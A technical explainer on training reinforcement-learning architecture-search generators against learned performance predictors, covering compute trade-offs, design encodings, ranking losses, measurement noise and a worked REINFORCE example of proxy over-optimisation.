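# Learned surrogate rewards for reinforcement-learning search over system architectures

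## Why train on a learned reward instead of real evaluations?

Architecture search is the automatic design of a system's structure, such as the layers of a neural network, the links between the agents in a team or the layout of a chip. People define a space of permitted designs and a way of scoring them, and an algorithm searches that space for a design that scores well. Some algorithms use reinforcement learning to train a model that proposes designs, with each proposal's score as the reward.

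Measuring the accuracy of a neural network design requires training the network, which typically takes hours, and reinforcement learning can need thousands of these measurements before it proposes good designs. A learned surrogate reward replaces most of them with predictions. Researchers measure some designs in full, fit a model that estimates a new design's score from its description, and then use the estimates to train the model that proposes designs.

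### A controller that writes networks

The usual starting point for reinforcement-learning architecture search is Zoph and Le's *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Its main task was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. A small recurrent network, the controller, designs an image classifier layer by layer. Each layer applies filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image. The controller chooses the filters' height (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), their width (from the same list), their number (24, 36, 48 or 64) and which earlier layers feed into the new one. It makes each choice by computing probabilities and drawing from them at random, then takes the result as input for the next choice. The three filter choices alone allow 64 versions of a layer, so a 15-layer network has around 10^27 possible forms, not counting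 the connections.

The controller proposes a network, and the system builds it, trains it for 50 epochs (passes through the 45,000 training images) and measures its accuracy on 5,000 held-out images. The reward is the cube of the best accuracy from the last five epochs. Cubing enlarges differences between high accuracies, so going from 90% to 95% raises the reward from 0.73 to 0.86. The system then updates the controller's weights to make the choices behind a better-than-usual network more likely and those behind a worse one less likely, and the controller proposes another network.

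Zoph and Le ran 100 copies of the controller, each training eight networks at a time, which used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) at once. The search went through 12,800 networks. After some tuning of its training settings and with 40 extra filters in every layer, the best design had a test error of 3.65%, about level with the best human designs of the time, two versions of DenseNet at 3.74% and 3.46%. On a second task, language modelling, the controller did better than random sampling, both on the single best model and on the average of the top ones, so the learning does contribute something.

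Real evaluation also takes a great deal of compute. Baker, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerating Neural Architecture Search Using Performance Prediction*, put the CIFAR-10 run at 10,000 GPU-days, or about 19 GPU-hours per network. The controller is tiny (two layers of 35 units), so nearly all of that compute goes to evaluating the networks it proposes.

### The terms

Zoph and Le's controller is an *architecture generator*, a model that outputs architectures and is trained during the search. In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a *policy*. The *reward* is the number assigned to each proposed architecture. The *policy gradient* method updates the model's parameters to make a sampled architecture more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a reference value, the *baseline*. Zoph and Le used a moving average of the accuracies of earlier networks as the baseline.

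A *true evaluation* means building, running or simulating a design in full, and the *true score* is the performance that results. What counts as "in full" is partly a convention. In Zoph and Le's search, 50 epochs of training counts as the true evaluation, although they trained the winning architecture for longer afterwards. A *predictor* is a model that learns from architectures with known true scores and estimates the score of a new one, called the *predicted score*, without running it.

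Often the exact value of a predicted score matters less than whether the scores put designs in the right order, which *rank correlation* measures. One version, Kendall's tau, is the share of design pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It runs from 1 (same order) to −1 (reversed), so a tau of 0.5 means that three in four pairs are in the right order. Spearman's rho, the other common version, compares each design's position in the predicted ranking with its position in the true ranking.

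*KL divergence* measures how far training has moved the generator from where it began. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between a design's probability now and its probability at the start, taken over the designs that the trained generator produces. If nothing has changed, it is zero. If the generator began by spreading its proposals evenly over a space and now spreads them evenly over a thousandth of it, the KL divergence is the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9. Predictors learn from one population of designs, and a generator that has moved a long way may propose designs of a quite different kind, a problem known as *distribution shift*.

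Results about predictors do not automatically carry over from one use to another. A predicted score can be the reward in policy-gradient training, guide another search method, or only rank a list of candidates. In the two examples below, it guides evolutionary search, which keeps and mutates good designs without training a generator. *YOLO-NAS-Bench* (2026) uses the predicted accuracy of object detectors to decide which ones survive. In *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026), a predictor screens the offspring, and only a selected few are actually trained. Their measured results are then added to the predictor's data.

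### Other cheap signals

A learned predictor is one of several ways to avoid full training. *How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?* (White, Zela and colleagues, 2021) compared 31 methods by how much computation they need once, before the search, and how much they need for each candidate. These two measures distinguish the options well. The table adds hand-written formulas, which the paper's comparison did not include.

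| Signal | Paid once | Paid for every candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened training | nothing | minutes to hours of training |
| Extrapolated training curve | nothing, or around 100 full trainings | minutes to hours of training |
| Shared weights | training one large network | a quick test |
| Score from an untrained network | nothing | seconds |
| Hand-written cost formula | nothing | next to nothing |
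| Learned predictor | often hundreds of full trainings | under a second |

The most obvious way to reduce computation is to shorten training. *MnasNet* (Tan and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to design image classifiers for phones, and trained each candidate for only five epochs on ImageNet, a large photo collection. The search covered about 8,000 networks in 4.5 days on 64 of Google's TPU chips, or about 50 chip-minutes per network, and only the top 15 received full training. This approach assumes that networks ahead after five epochs will still be ahead at the end. Tan and colleagues also considered the older shortcut of searching on a small dataset, but found that it fails when the reward includes speed, because the networks then have to be enlarged for the larger task.

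Sharing weights between candidate networks reduces the compute needed much further. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) objected that the standard search trains every network to convergence, measures its accuracy and then discards its weights. They put all candidates inside one large network, so that each candidate is a subset of its connections and uses its weights. Training alternates between the shared weights and a policy-gradient controller, whose reward is a candidate's accuracy on one small batch of validation images. The search took under 16 hours on a single GPU, less than a thousandth of the GPU-hours of the standard search. It found a CIFAR-10 network with 2.89% error, against 2.65% for a search that used much more compute.

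Rewards based on shared weights only partly match the true ranking of networks. In *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2020) built a space of only 64 networks and trained each one separately ten times to get a reliable true ranking. Rankings from shared weights agreed with it at a tau of 0.46 to 0.51 on average. A single round of separate training reached 0.80 because even real measurements are noisy, and a surrogate should not be expected to do better. The network that shared weights ranked first was, on average, between 15th and 19th in the true ranking. Shared weights identified bad networks well but were poor at telling the good ones apart. This makes them an unreliable way to pick the best network, though they may be enough to find a decent one in a space where most designs are respectable.

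Scores computed from untrained networks take even less compute. SynFlow, for example, uses no data. It multiplies the initial weights along each path through the network and adds up the products. White and colleagues found that on two benchmarks, SynFlow and one similar score, at three seconds each, ranked networks better than every trained predictor did after 30 hours of set-up. On NAS-Bench-201, one of those benchmarks, however, fully training a network takes about five hours, so in 30 hours a predictor gets only about six networks to learn from. And on DARTS, a far larger space of roughly 10^18 designs, none of the six such scores in the study did well.

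*NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (Krishnakumar, White and colleagues, 2022) ran a broader test of 13 such scores on 28 tasks. The scores took 2.6 seconds to compute on average. Only a few worked well across most tasks, and simple counts of parameters and of arithmetic operations were competitive with the more sophisticated formulas. This may be partly because many of the scores favour large networks, a bias that the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) lists among their main weaknesses. Newer scores are more robust. Those in *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) lose some rank correlation when moved from NAS-Bench-201 to the larger NAS-Bench-101, but less than most.

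People can write a formula by hand to estimate a network's speed or size, but not its accuracy. The standard formula counts the network's multiplications and additions. Relying on this count is risky. Tan and colleagues note that MobileNet and NASNet need almost the same number of operations (575 and 564 million), but MobileNet takes 113 milliseconds on a phone and NASNet takes 183. They found latency hard to approximate, so they timed every candidate on real phones. Later the same year, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *ProxylessNAS*, fitted a latency model whose predictions followed the measured times closely enough to replace timing on phones.

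*Latency-Aware Differentiable Neural Architecture Search* (2020) gives the cleanest comparison of a formula, the operation count, with a learned latency predictor. Among networks with similar operation counts, the search guided by the predictor found faster ones than the search guided by the count. A predictor can account for how a network is connected, which an operation count ignores. Training the predictor took 0.4 GPU-days. The search was gradient-based, so the result is not evidence about policy-gradient rewards. *ProxylessNAS* is more relevant to those rewards because, besides a gradient-based version, it has one trained by policy gradient on a reward that combines accuracy with latency. In its phone searches, the latency came from a fitted model.

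### Predicting the end of a training curve

People who train networks by hand often stop a run early when its accuracy curve looks unpromising. Baker and colleagues automated this judgement. They trained 100 networks to the end, then used them to fit simple regression models that predict a network's final accuracy from the first part of its accuracy curve, its number of layers and weights, and its training settings. During the search, the prediction and its error margin are updated after each epoch of a network's training. Training stops once the probability that the network will fail to beat the best one so far reaches 99%, and the search uses the predicted accuracy in place of the final one.

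Predictions from the first quarter of the curve and the other inputs explained about 94% of the variance in final accuracy for networks from MetaQNN, an earlier search of their own. They first estimated the savings by replaying finished training runs. This could test whether the rule would have kept the best network, but not whether a learner still learns when some of its rewards are predictions. So they reran MetaQNN, which uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each choice and doesn't use a policy gradient. The rerun was 3.8 times faster, and its top networks reached just under 93% accuracy after longer training, about the same as the original's.

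Baker and colleagues claim speed-ups of 3 to 6 times. The 3.8-times speed-up deserves the most weight because it comes from a live search, although it is from a single run with a deliberately cautious stopping rule. They lacked the hardware to repeat Zoph and Le's experiment.

The speedup is limited because the regression's main input is the start of the learning curve, and every candidate has to be partly trained to produce one. *Efficient Evaluation Methods for Neural Architecture Search* (2023) accordingly splits the running time of such methods into building the model and partly training each candidate. If candidates get through a quarter of their training on average, even a perfectly accurate regression can't make the search more than four times faster. The rerun seems to have been close to that limit. The original MetaQNN trained 2,700 networks. If the rerun covered as many, being 3.8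 times faster means it used as much compute as about 710 full trainings. Without the first 100 networks, which were fully trained, that leaves a little under a quarter of a full training for each of the other 2,600.

Baker and colleagues could not have dropped the learning curve with the inputs they had. Using only the number of layers and weights, explained variance fell to 27% on the MetaQNN networks. It was 84% on a family of residual networks, so some spaces are much easier to predict than others. These inputs leave out the wiring entirely, and a predictor that uses the whole design should do better. The attraction of such a predictor is that it needs no learning curve. *ONNX-Net* (2025), an attempt at one that accepts any network in a common file format, argues that even partial training has to be repeated for each new network, while a prediction takes almost no time by comparison.

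### When the predictor pays for itself

Let *M* be the number of designs that need a score during reinforcement learning, *n* the number that researchers measure to train the predictor, and *v* the number they measure to check it. A search on real measurements costs *M* true evaluations. With a predictor the cost is *n* + *v* true evaluations plus *M* predictions. At a second apiece, 12,800 predictions take under four hours, which is nothing beside 10,000 GPU-days. So the predictor saves evaluations only if

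*n* + *v* < *M*,

and it is worth the trouble only if the left side is well below the right. The table takes *M* from two real searches and one imaginary small one. The values of *n* and *v* are illustrative, though 1,000 measured designs is also where *YOLO-NAS-Bench* started.

| Search | *M* | *n* | *v* | *M* ÷ (*n* + *v*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 12,800 | 1,000 | 200 | 10.7 |
| MetaQNN | 2,700 | 1,000 | 200 | 2.3 |
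| MetaQNN, small training set | 2,700 | 100 | 50 | 18 |
| A small search | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.8 |

The predictor would cut Zoph and Le's search from 10,000 GPU-days to roughly 940. It would save less compute on MetaQNN than Baker and colleagues saved by stopping runs early, and in the small search it would use more compute than it saved.

The third row looks best but is the least trustworthy. Its 100 networks match the number Baker and colleagues had when their architecture inputs explained 27% of the variance. Better inputs and an easier search space can improve predictions from so few networks. On NAS-Bench-201, White and colleagues got a tau of 0.73 from boosted decision trees with a set-up budget of a million GPU-seconds, equivalent to about 56 full trainings, but that space holds only 15,625 designs. No formula gives the right *n*, and an *n* small enough to promise large compute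 savings may produce a predictor too weak to train on.

*M* should count the real measurements that a direct search would have needed to find an equally good design. For Zoph and Le that is at most 12,800, however many predictions the generator trains on. Predictions take so little compute that a generator can train on ten million of them, but counting these as ten million saved evaluations would overstate the method's benefit. The benefit also depends on how much time and compute each real evaluation takes. Timing a network on a phone was quick enough that Tan and colleagues could do it for all 8,000 candidates, but training each candidate to the end was infeasible.

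If one predictor serves several searches over the same space and task, they share the *n* measurements used to train it, and even the small search in the last row could save measurements overall. Each search still needs its own *v*, because each generator ends up in a different part of the space. People on a tight budget may be tempted to cut *v*, but this is dangerous because training against a predictor can raise the predicted score while the true score falls (over-optimisation), and without fresh measurements the search would look like a success. If the checks find a problem, the usual repair is to measure more designs and retrain the predictor, so a budget with no slack in *n* leaves no room for it.

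## How is a performance predictor built?

### Choosing the designs to measure

A predictor learns from the *n* designs that researchers measure, so building one starts with choosing those designs. The simplest choice is a random sample. Deng and Xiao (2026), in *From Regression to Inference*, measure a small random sample of neural networks, fit a predictor, use it only to rank every other network in the space, and then measure the 30 that rank highest.

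A trained generator should end up producing networks in the best 1%, but a random sample of 100 networks contains only one of these on average. Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Functions for Predictor-based Neural Architecture Search*, found that a larger random sample generally improved the predictor's overall ranking but sometimes made it worse at picking out the best networks. They suspect that chance plays a part, because a small sample with several excellent networks can be more useful than a larger one made up mostly of poor networks.

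Records of earlier searches are another source of training data. *Transferrable Surrogates in Expressive Neural Architecture Search Spaces* (Qin, Kadlecová and colleagues, 2025) collected about 9,000 measured networks from eight evolutionary searches on CIFAR-10 and used most of them for training. However, such records are concentrated in the parts of the design space that the search explored. For reinforcement learning, samples from the untrained generator are a sensible start because they resemble the first designs the predictor will score. Later designs will look different, which is a good reason to save some measurements for updates.

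### Encoding a design

The *encoding* is the form in which a design enters the predictor. The most compact kind is a list of hand-picked features. Deng and Xiao use 13 numbers for each network in NAS-Bench-101, a collection of about 423,000 measured networks. Each network repeats a small module called a cell, which the features describe. Some features count the cell's operations and links. Others measure complexity along every path from the cell's input to its output. A 3×3 convolution (a layer of 3-by-3 filters) adds 3 to a path's total, a 1×1 convolution adds 2, and a pooling step, which shrinks or smooths the image, adds 1. Such lists suit small samples, but they lose information. A convolution followed by pooling can get the same numbers as pooling followed by that convolution, and the predictor must then give both designs the same score.

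A sequence encoding lists a design's choices in order, much as Zoph and Le's controller makes them, and writes each choice as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the chosen option. But the encoding depends on how the parts are numbered. In an example from *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search with Dual Contrastive Learning* (2025), a cell with a 3×3 and a 1×1 convolution becomes 100, 010 or 010, 100 depending on which convolution is listed first. The predictor may give these two encodings of the same network different scores. If its score is used as the reward, a generator could raise the reward just by renumbering the parts.

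A graph encoding avoids this. Each operation is a node, each data connection is a directed link, and a graph neural network computes the score by *message passing*, in which every node updates its own numbers using those of the nodes that feed into it. Take a design with three nodes. A is a 3×3 convolution that feeds both B, a pooling step, and C, a 1×1 convolution, and B also feeds C. Let each node start with two numbers, the first being 1 for a convolution and the second being 1 for pooling. In one round, each node keeps its own numbers and adds half the sum of its inputs' numbers:

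new(*v*) = old(*v*) + 0.5 × (sum of old(*u*) over all nodes *u* that feed *v*)

| Node | Inputs | Start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 3×3 convolution | none | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B, pooling | A | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| C, 1×1 convolution | A and B | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) |

A and C started out identical but now differ because they occupy different places in the design. The network then averages the nodes, which gives (1, 0.5), and turns the average into a score. If the score is 0.90 + 0.04 × (first number) − 0.02 × (second number), the design scores 0.93. Cutting the link from A to C changes C's numbers to (1, 0.5) and lowers the score to about 0.923, although the operations are the same. Renaming the nodes doesn't change the score, because sums and averages don't depend on order. Real predictors learn the weights (here 0.5, 0.04 and −0.02), use far longer lists of numbers, add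 a non-linear step and run several rounds. In a plain chain from A to B to C, information about A takes two rounds to reach C.

Text is the most general encoding, since almost any system has a written description. In *Regression Language Models for Code*, Akhauri, Song and colleagues (2025) train a language model to read a network's full ONNX file (a common file format for networks) and output the network's accuracy. These files are typically between 2,000 and 23,000 tokens, depending on the search space. Qin and colleagues use a shorter text. Their search space, einspace, generates networks from a grammar, and they encode each network as the list of grammar rules that produced it, plus the data sizes at each step.

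### Choosing a model

The type of model depends largely on the encoding. Feature lists suit small neural networks and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Sequences suit recurrent networks, which read one item at a time. Graphs and text each have models designed for them.

The choice of predictor can greatly affect how well networks are ranked. Akhauri and colleagues compared predictors on five families of image classifiers, using very few measured networks from the target family (16 for three of the families, 100 for DARTS). A small neural network that read the plain table of connections had an average Kendall's tau of 0.05, close to guessing. A graph neural network reached 0.43, the best earlier predictor (FLAN) reached 0.459, and the language model reached 0.461. FLAN and the language model are effectively tied, but of the two, only FLAN needs scores from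 untrained networks. Even the best predictor orders only about 73% of network pairs correctly.

On CIFAR-10 networks from einspace, Qin and colleagues got a tau of 0.61 from a fine-tuned language model and 0.51 from a random forest. A second table in the same paper gives the random forest 0.65 on CIFAR-10, so the language model's lead is uncertain. Prompting a general-purpose chat model with a few examples works much worse. Qin and colleagues got at best 0.26 this way, and Akhauri and colleagues also found prompting consistently weaker than training. The prompted models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

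### Choosing a loss

The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and it decides which mistakes count. Write *y*ᵢ for the true score of design *i* and *s*ᵢ for its predicted score. The *squared-error* loss over *n* designs is

(1/*n*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ)²

It makes the predictor good at estimating actual values. The *pairwise* loss takes every pair in which design *i* is truly better than design *j* and averages

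max(0, *m* − (*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))

over those pairs. A pair adds nothing once the better design leads by the margin *m*, so this loss makes the predictor good at comparing two designs. A *listwise* loss scores the whole ranking. The common version, ListMLE, numbers the designs from truly best (1) to truly worst (*n*) and computes

−Σ log [ exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*ᵢ) + exp(*s*ᵢ₊₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)) ]

Each term measures how strongly the scores favour design *i* over all the designs ranked below it. Training on this loss makes the predictor good at ordering a full list.

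A small example shows how far the losses can disagree. Two designs have true accuracies of 0.94 and 0.93, and the margin is 0.01.

| | Predictor P | Predictor Q |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted scores | 0.935 and 0.936 | 0.80 and 0.70 |
| Squared error | 0.00003 | 0.036 |
| Pairwise loss | 0.011 | 0 |
| Listwise loss | 0.694 | 0.644 |

P predicts the values almost exactly but puts them in the wrong order, while Q's predictions are far off but in the right order. Squared error is about 1,000 times lower for P, but the other two losses are lower for Q.

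Ji and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far, testing eight losses on 13 tasks in five search spaces. Besides plain regression and ranking losses, they tested *weighted* losses, which count mistakes on high-scoring designs more heavily. They used one graph-based predictor for most tests, tuned the settings separately for each loss and averaged over 30 runs. Weighted losses were best at finding top designs in all the spaces where they ran this test, and ranking losses gave the most consistent overall ranking. But when extremely few designs had been measured, ranking losses found better top designs than weighted losses, which overemphasized designs that looked good only within the small sample.

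Two other predictors were also tested on NAS-Bench-201, with 1% of its networks (about 156) as training data. The table gives each predictor's tau and the true rank of the best network among its top ten. WARP is a weighted pairwise loss.

| Loss | Small network: best true rank | Small network: tau | Transformer: best true rank | Transformer: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 251 | 0.43 | 147 | 0.62 |
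| Pairwise | 24 | 0.65 | 8 | 0.67 |
| ListMLE | 23 | 0.66 | 22 | 0.68 |
| WARP | 113 | 0.43 | 4 | 0.65 |

For the transformer, changing the loss barely affects tau, but it moves the true rank of the best network in the predicted top ten from 147th to 4th. WARP is excellent with the transformer but poor with the small network, which Ji and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A loss should therefore be tested on the model at hand before it is chosen.

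The gaps shrink when a search can correct mistakes with real measurements. In evolutionary searches of NAS-Bench-101 with 150 real evaluations, a predictor trained with squared error led to a network with 6.06% test error, and one trained with the pairwise loss led to a network with 5.83%. Switching from a ranking loss to a weighted one partway through gave 5.80%. The best network in the whole space has 5.68%. Ji and colleagues chose the pair of losses and the switching point for each task, so some of the gain from switching may come from tuning.

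None of these experiments trained a generator on the predicted scores, a use for which ranking losses have a drawback. A policy gradient uses the size of the difference between the reward and the baseline, and pairwise and listwise losses don't tie that size to real accuracy. The ListMLE loss even keeps falling as the gaps between correctly ordered scores widen. Anyone using such scores as rewards should first rescale them or convert them to ranks. Adding a squared-error term to the ranking loss, as Deng and Xiao do, also ties the scores to real values. In Ji and colleagues' tests, however, one such mixture landed between pure regression and pure ranking on every measure.

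### Fitting and updating

*Progressive Neural Architecture Search*, by Liu, Zoph and colleagues (2017), is an early example of the full cycle of fitting, predicting, measuring and refitting. It builds cells out of blocks. Each block takes two inputs, applies one of eight operations to each and adds the results. The search first trains all 136 distinct one-block cells and fits a predictor to their accuracies. It then extends the cells by one block in every possible way, predicts the accuracy of each extension, trains the 256 with the highest predictions and updates the predictor. It repeats these steps until the cells have five blocks. The predictor therefore learns from cells of up to *b* blocks and scores cells of *b* + 1 blocks. The search uses the predictor to rank candidates and does not train a generator.

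Liu and colleagues tried a recurrent network, which processed the cell as a sequence, and a simpler network that averaged over the blocks. They also tried ensembles of five of each, fitting each member from scratch to a different four-fifths of the data. To test the predictors, they trained 10,000 random cells of each size above one block and repeatedly fitted the predictors to samples of 256. The first number in each table entry is Spearman's rho for cells of the size used for fitting, and the second is for cells one block larger.

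| Cell size | Simple | Recurrent | Five simple | Five recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 blocks | 0.94, 0.11 | 0.97, 0.20 | 0.98, 0.16 | 0.97, 0.16 |
| 2 → 3 blocks | 0.86, 0.45 | 1.00, 0.42 | 0.79, 0.53 | 0.91, 0.42 |
| 3 → 4 blocks | 0.71, 0.47 | 0.69, 0.40 | 0.63, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.47 |
| 4 → 5 blocks | 0.64, 0.44 | 0.79, 0.41 | 0.65, 0.47 | 0.58, 0.42 |

Part of the drop is ordinary overfitting rather than distribution shift, because the first number in each pair comes from cells the predictor had trained on. A fair test would have included new cells of the same size. The second numbers are still informative. They start barely above zero and settle between 0.4 and 0.5, and the ensemble of simple networks does best from three blocks on.

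Even with predictors this weak, the search matched a reinforcement-learning search that used measured accuracies, and it trained 1,160 networks instead of 5,808. Weak predictions were enough because the search trained 256 networks at every step, used their measured accuracies to correct the predictor, and chose the final winner by measured accuracy. A generator that trains on predictions alone has no measured accuracies to correct its predictor or choose the winner.

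More recent work also updates its predictors. The updated ensemble in *YOLO-NAS-Bench* explained about 82% of the variance in detector accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.75. An evolutionary search using its predictions then found four detectors that, after full training, had a better trade-off between accuracy and speed than the official YOLO models.

### When measurements are scarce

Testing a team of language-model agents takes several model calls per question. Trirat, Jeong and Hwang (2025), in *Multi-View Encoders for Performance Prediction in LLM-Based Agentic Workflows*, built Agentic Predictor to estimate whether a team, or workflow, will solve a given task. It encodes the workflow in three ways. A graph neural network processes the links between agents, with each agent's prompt and code attached to its node. One small network processes the complete code, and another processes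 the complete prompt text. A final network merges the three encodings, adds a description of the task and outputs a probability of success. The workflow's predicted score is the average of these probabilities across tasks.

On FLORA-Bench, a collection of measured workflows, the predictor judged 80.0% of cases correctly on average, against 78.4% for the best rival. Most of the information comes from the links. In a test on part of the data, the graph alone gave 83.5%, the code alone 80.3% and the prompts alone 74.8%. All three together gave 84.4%, but every pair did worse than the graph alone. This odd result suggests that the gain from combining them is fragile.

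Trirat and colleagues deal with scarce labels by first training the encoder on workflows that nobody has run. The encoder learns to reconstruct its inputs from a compressed version and to match the code, prompts and graph that belong to the same workflow. Neither task needs a measured score, so they could use about 232,000 unlabelled samples. With labels for only a tenth of the training data, the predictor's accuracy stayed above 73%, while that of rival predictors fell closer to 70%. Pretraining therefore helps when labels are scarce, but it doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar designs. When the predictor was trained on workflows from one design system, AFlow, and tested on those from another, G-Designer, its accuracy was 62%, compared with about 76% after training on G-Designer's own workflows.

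Trirat and colleagues also used the predictions as the reward in AFlow's search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the workflow without policy-gradient training. The resulting workflows averaged 74.4% on seven benchmarks, against 84.2% with true evaluations and 62.6% with random rewards. Most of the ten-point loss relative to true evaluations comes from HotpotQA, where the score was 13.4% instead of 69.9%. They had optimised that workflow on a different set of questions, so the low score is mainly a failure of transfer. On the five benchmarks without transfer, the loss averages about three points.

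Measurements from other tasks can also help train a predictor. Qin and colleagues trained a language model and a random forest on CIFAR-10 networks, then used them to rank networks on eight other tasks. All the networks came from one search space, einspace, so the transfer was only between datasets. With 1,000 training networks, the average tau was 0.36 for the language model and 0.40 for the random forest. With 7,000, the language model improved to 0.45, while the random forest barely changed, at 0.39.

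They also held out each of the eight tasks in turn and trained on the other seven. Each model did better on four tasks. Tau ranged from about 0.2 on the music task Isabella to about 0.65 on the text task Gutenberg, so a transferred predictor should be checked on the new task before use.

Their evolutionary searches used the fine-tuned language model in two ways. As a filter, it picked five of every 20 new networks for real training, and the search beat ordinary evolution on seven of nine tasks. When the model's predictions were the sole objective and only the finalists were really trained, the search did worse than ordinary evolution on seven of the nine. On AddNIST, for example, the final accuracy was 85% with the filter, 71% with ordinary evolution and 48% with predictions alone. The second use is closer to a surrogate reward, although no generator was involved and the results are noisy,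 with only three runs per task.

### Several outputs

Most searches need to limit resource use, such as latency, while improving accuracy. The simplest approach is to train a separate predictor for each quantity. A shared encoder with one output layer per quantity is more efficient, but researchers must put the quantities on similar scales so that errors in milliseconds don't outweigh errors in accuracy. With either design, predicting the quantities individually is better than predicting a combined reward, because researchers can then change the trade-off without refitting the predictor.

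Akhauri and colleagues object that separate output layers treat the quantities as unrelated once the encoding is fixed. In reality, a network that turns out unusually fast may also turn out less accurate. Their language model writes the numbers one after another, so that each depends on the earlier ones:

*p*(accuracy, latency | design) = *p*(accuracy | design) × *p*(latency | design, accuracy)

The predictor was trained to output accuracy and then latency on four devices, and plots of its predictions show accuracy and latency rising together. The effect of this link on the quality of the predictions was not measured. If the reward is accuracy minus a multiple of latency, the link doesn't affect the average reward, which depends only on average accuracy and average latency. The link does affect the average reward if there is a hard limit, such as zero reward above 80 milliseconds.

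### Noise in the measurements

Training the same network twice from different random starting weights gives two different accuracies. Let *t* be a design's average over many trainings and *e* the random error of a single one, so that the measured score is *t* + *e*. Even a perfect predictor, one that outputs *t* exactly, will not match single measurements perfectly. If the errors are independent of *t*, its correlation with them is

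√( var(*t*) / (var(*t*) + var(*e*)) )

Suppose that performance across a whole design space has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The correlation can then be at most 0.96. Among the best designs, the standard deviation of performance might be only 0.2 points, which lowers the limit to 0.55. Noise that hardly matters at the start of a search can thus hide most of the differences between designs near the end. Zhang and colleagues' single rounds of real training fell short of the reliable ranking for the same reason.

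A narrow spread of values makes ranking hard even for quantities with little noise. Akhauri and colleagues had their model rank computer programs by memory use. The relative spread in memory use for the five problems with the worst rankings was about a seventh of that for the five with the best rankings.

Noise also affects the choice of loss. If two networks truly differ by 0.1 points and the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, single measurements rank them wrongly about 41% of the time, and a pairwise loss trains on those errors. Leaving out pairs with very close scores is an easy precaution. Losses that give more weight to the highest measured scores risk overweighting lucky results. Noise can be even larger for agent workflows. A workflow that solves 80% of questions in the long run has a standard error of four percentage points on a fresh set of 100.

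Averaging *r* trainings of the same design divides the noise variance by *r* but uses *r* measurements. For fitting, measuring a new design is usually more useful than repeating an old one, because the model already averages over similar designs. Repeats are more useful for the *v* designs set aside for checking, especially those near the top of the ranking, where a single unlucky training can make a good predictor look bad.

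## How does a predicted score train an architecture generator?

Once the predictor works, the search loop looks much like Zoph and Le's, except that the reward is now a predicted score.

### The REINFORCE update

REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method. With a predictor as the reward, one round goes as follows.

1. The generator samples *N* architectures, making one choice at a time. The probability of a whole architecture *a*, written π(*a*), is the product of the probabilities of its choices.
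2. The predictor outputs a score *s*(*a*) for each one.
3. The algorithm subtracts the baseline *b* from each score. The result is the *advantage* of that architecture.
4. The algorithm changes the generator's parameters θ:

θ ← θ + η × (1/*N*) Σ (*s*(*a*) − *b*) ∇ log π(*a*)

Here ∇ log π(*a*) is the direction to move the parameters to make *a* more likely, and the learning rate η sets the step size. After many such rounds, researchers measure a few of the generator's designs in full.

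The formula uses the predictor's output but not its gradient, so the predictor can be a random forest and the designs can consist of discrete choices. But each design gets a single score, so all its choices get the same credit. If a network scores well despite one bad layer, the update makes that layer more likely too, and only averaging over many samples corrects this.

### A worked example

Take a generator that picks one of three designs. It stores an adjustable number for each, a *logit*, and converts the three logits into probabilities. Averaged over all possible samples, and with a learning rate of 1, the REINFORCE update to the logit of design *k* is

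π(*k*) × (*s*(*k*) − mean score)

where the mean weights each score by its design's probability. With the numbers below, the mean predicted score is 0.716 and the mean true score is 0.719.

| | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Predicted score | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Update from predicted scores | −0.0080 | +0.0072 | +0.0008 |
| True score | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
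| Update from true scores | +0.0005 | −0.0027 | +0.0022 |

Every prediction is within 0.03 of the true score, but the updates for A and B have the wrong sign. If training continues, nearly all the probability ends up on B. The average predicted score then rises from 0.716 to 0.74, while the average true score falls from 0.719 to 0.71, which is B's true score and the lowest of the three.

Drawing more samples wouldn't help, because these updates are already averages over unlimited samples. In a search on real measurements, much of the trouble is noise from having few samples per update. A predictor can score each sample with very little compute, so a search can use enough samples to nearly eliminate that noise, but the prediction errors remain.

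Write *e*(*k*) for the predicted score minus the true score. The update from predicted scores is then the true update plus

π(*k*) × (*e*(*k*) − mean error)

If the predictor rates every design 0.05 too high, each error equals the mean error, so this extra term is zero and the bias does no harm. Errors that differ between designs distort training, even when they are systematic. For example, a predictor that overrates only deep networks by 0.05 will push the generator towards deep networks.

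Even a constant bias can matter if something else in the reward depends on absolute values. If a search measures some designs and predicts the scores of the rest, a bias of +0.05 makes every predicted design look better than an equally good measured one. If the reward includes a bonus for passing a fixed accuracy, the same bias can give that bonus to designs that fall short.

### Limiting the update and normalising the scores

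Strictly, a batch of samples supports only one REINFORCE update, because afterwards the samples come from an outdated generator. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) takes several steps on one batch and limits how far they can go. Let ρ be a choice's probability under the new generator divided by its probability under the one that produced the sample, and let *A* be the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

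min( ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − λ, 1 + λ) × *A* )

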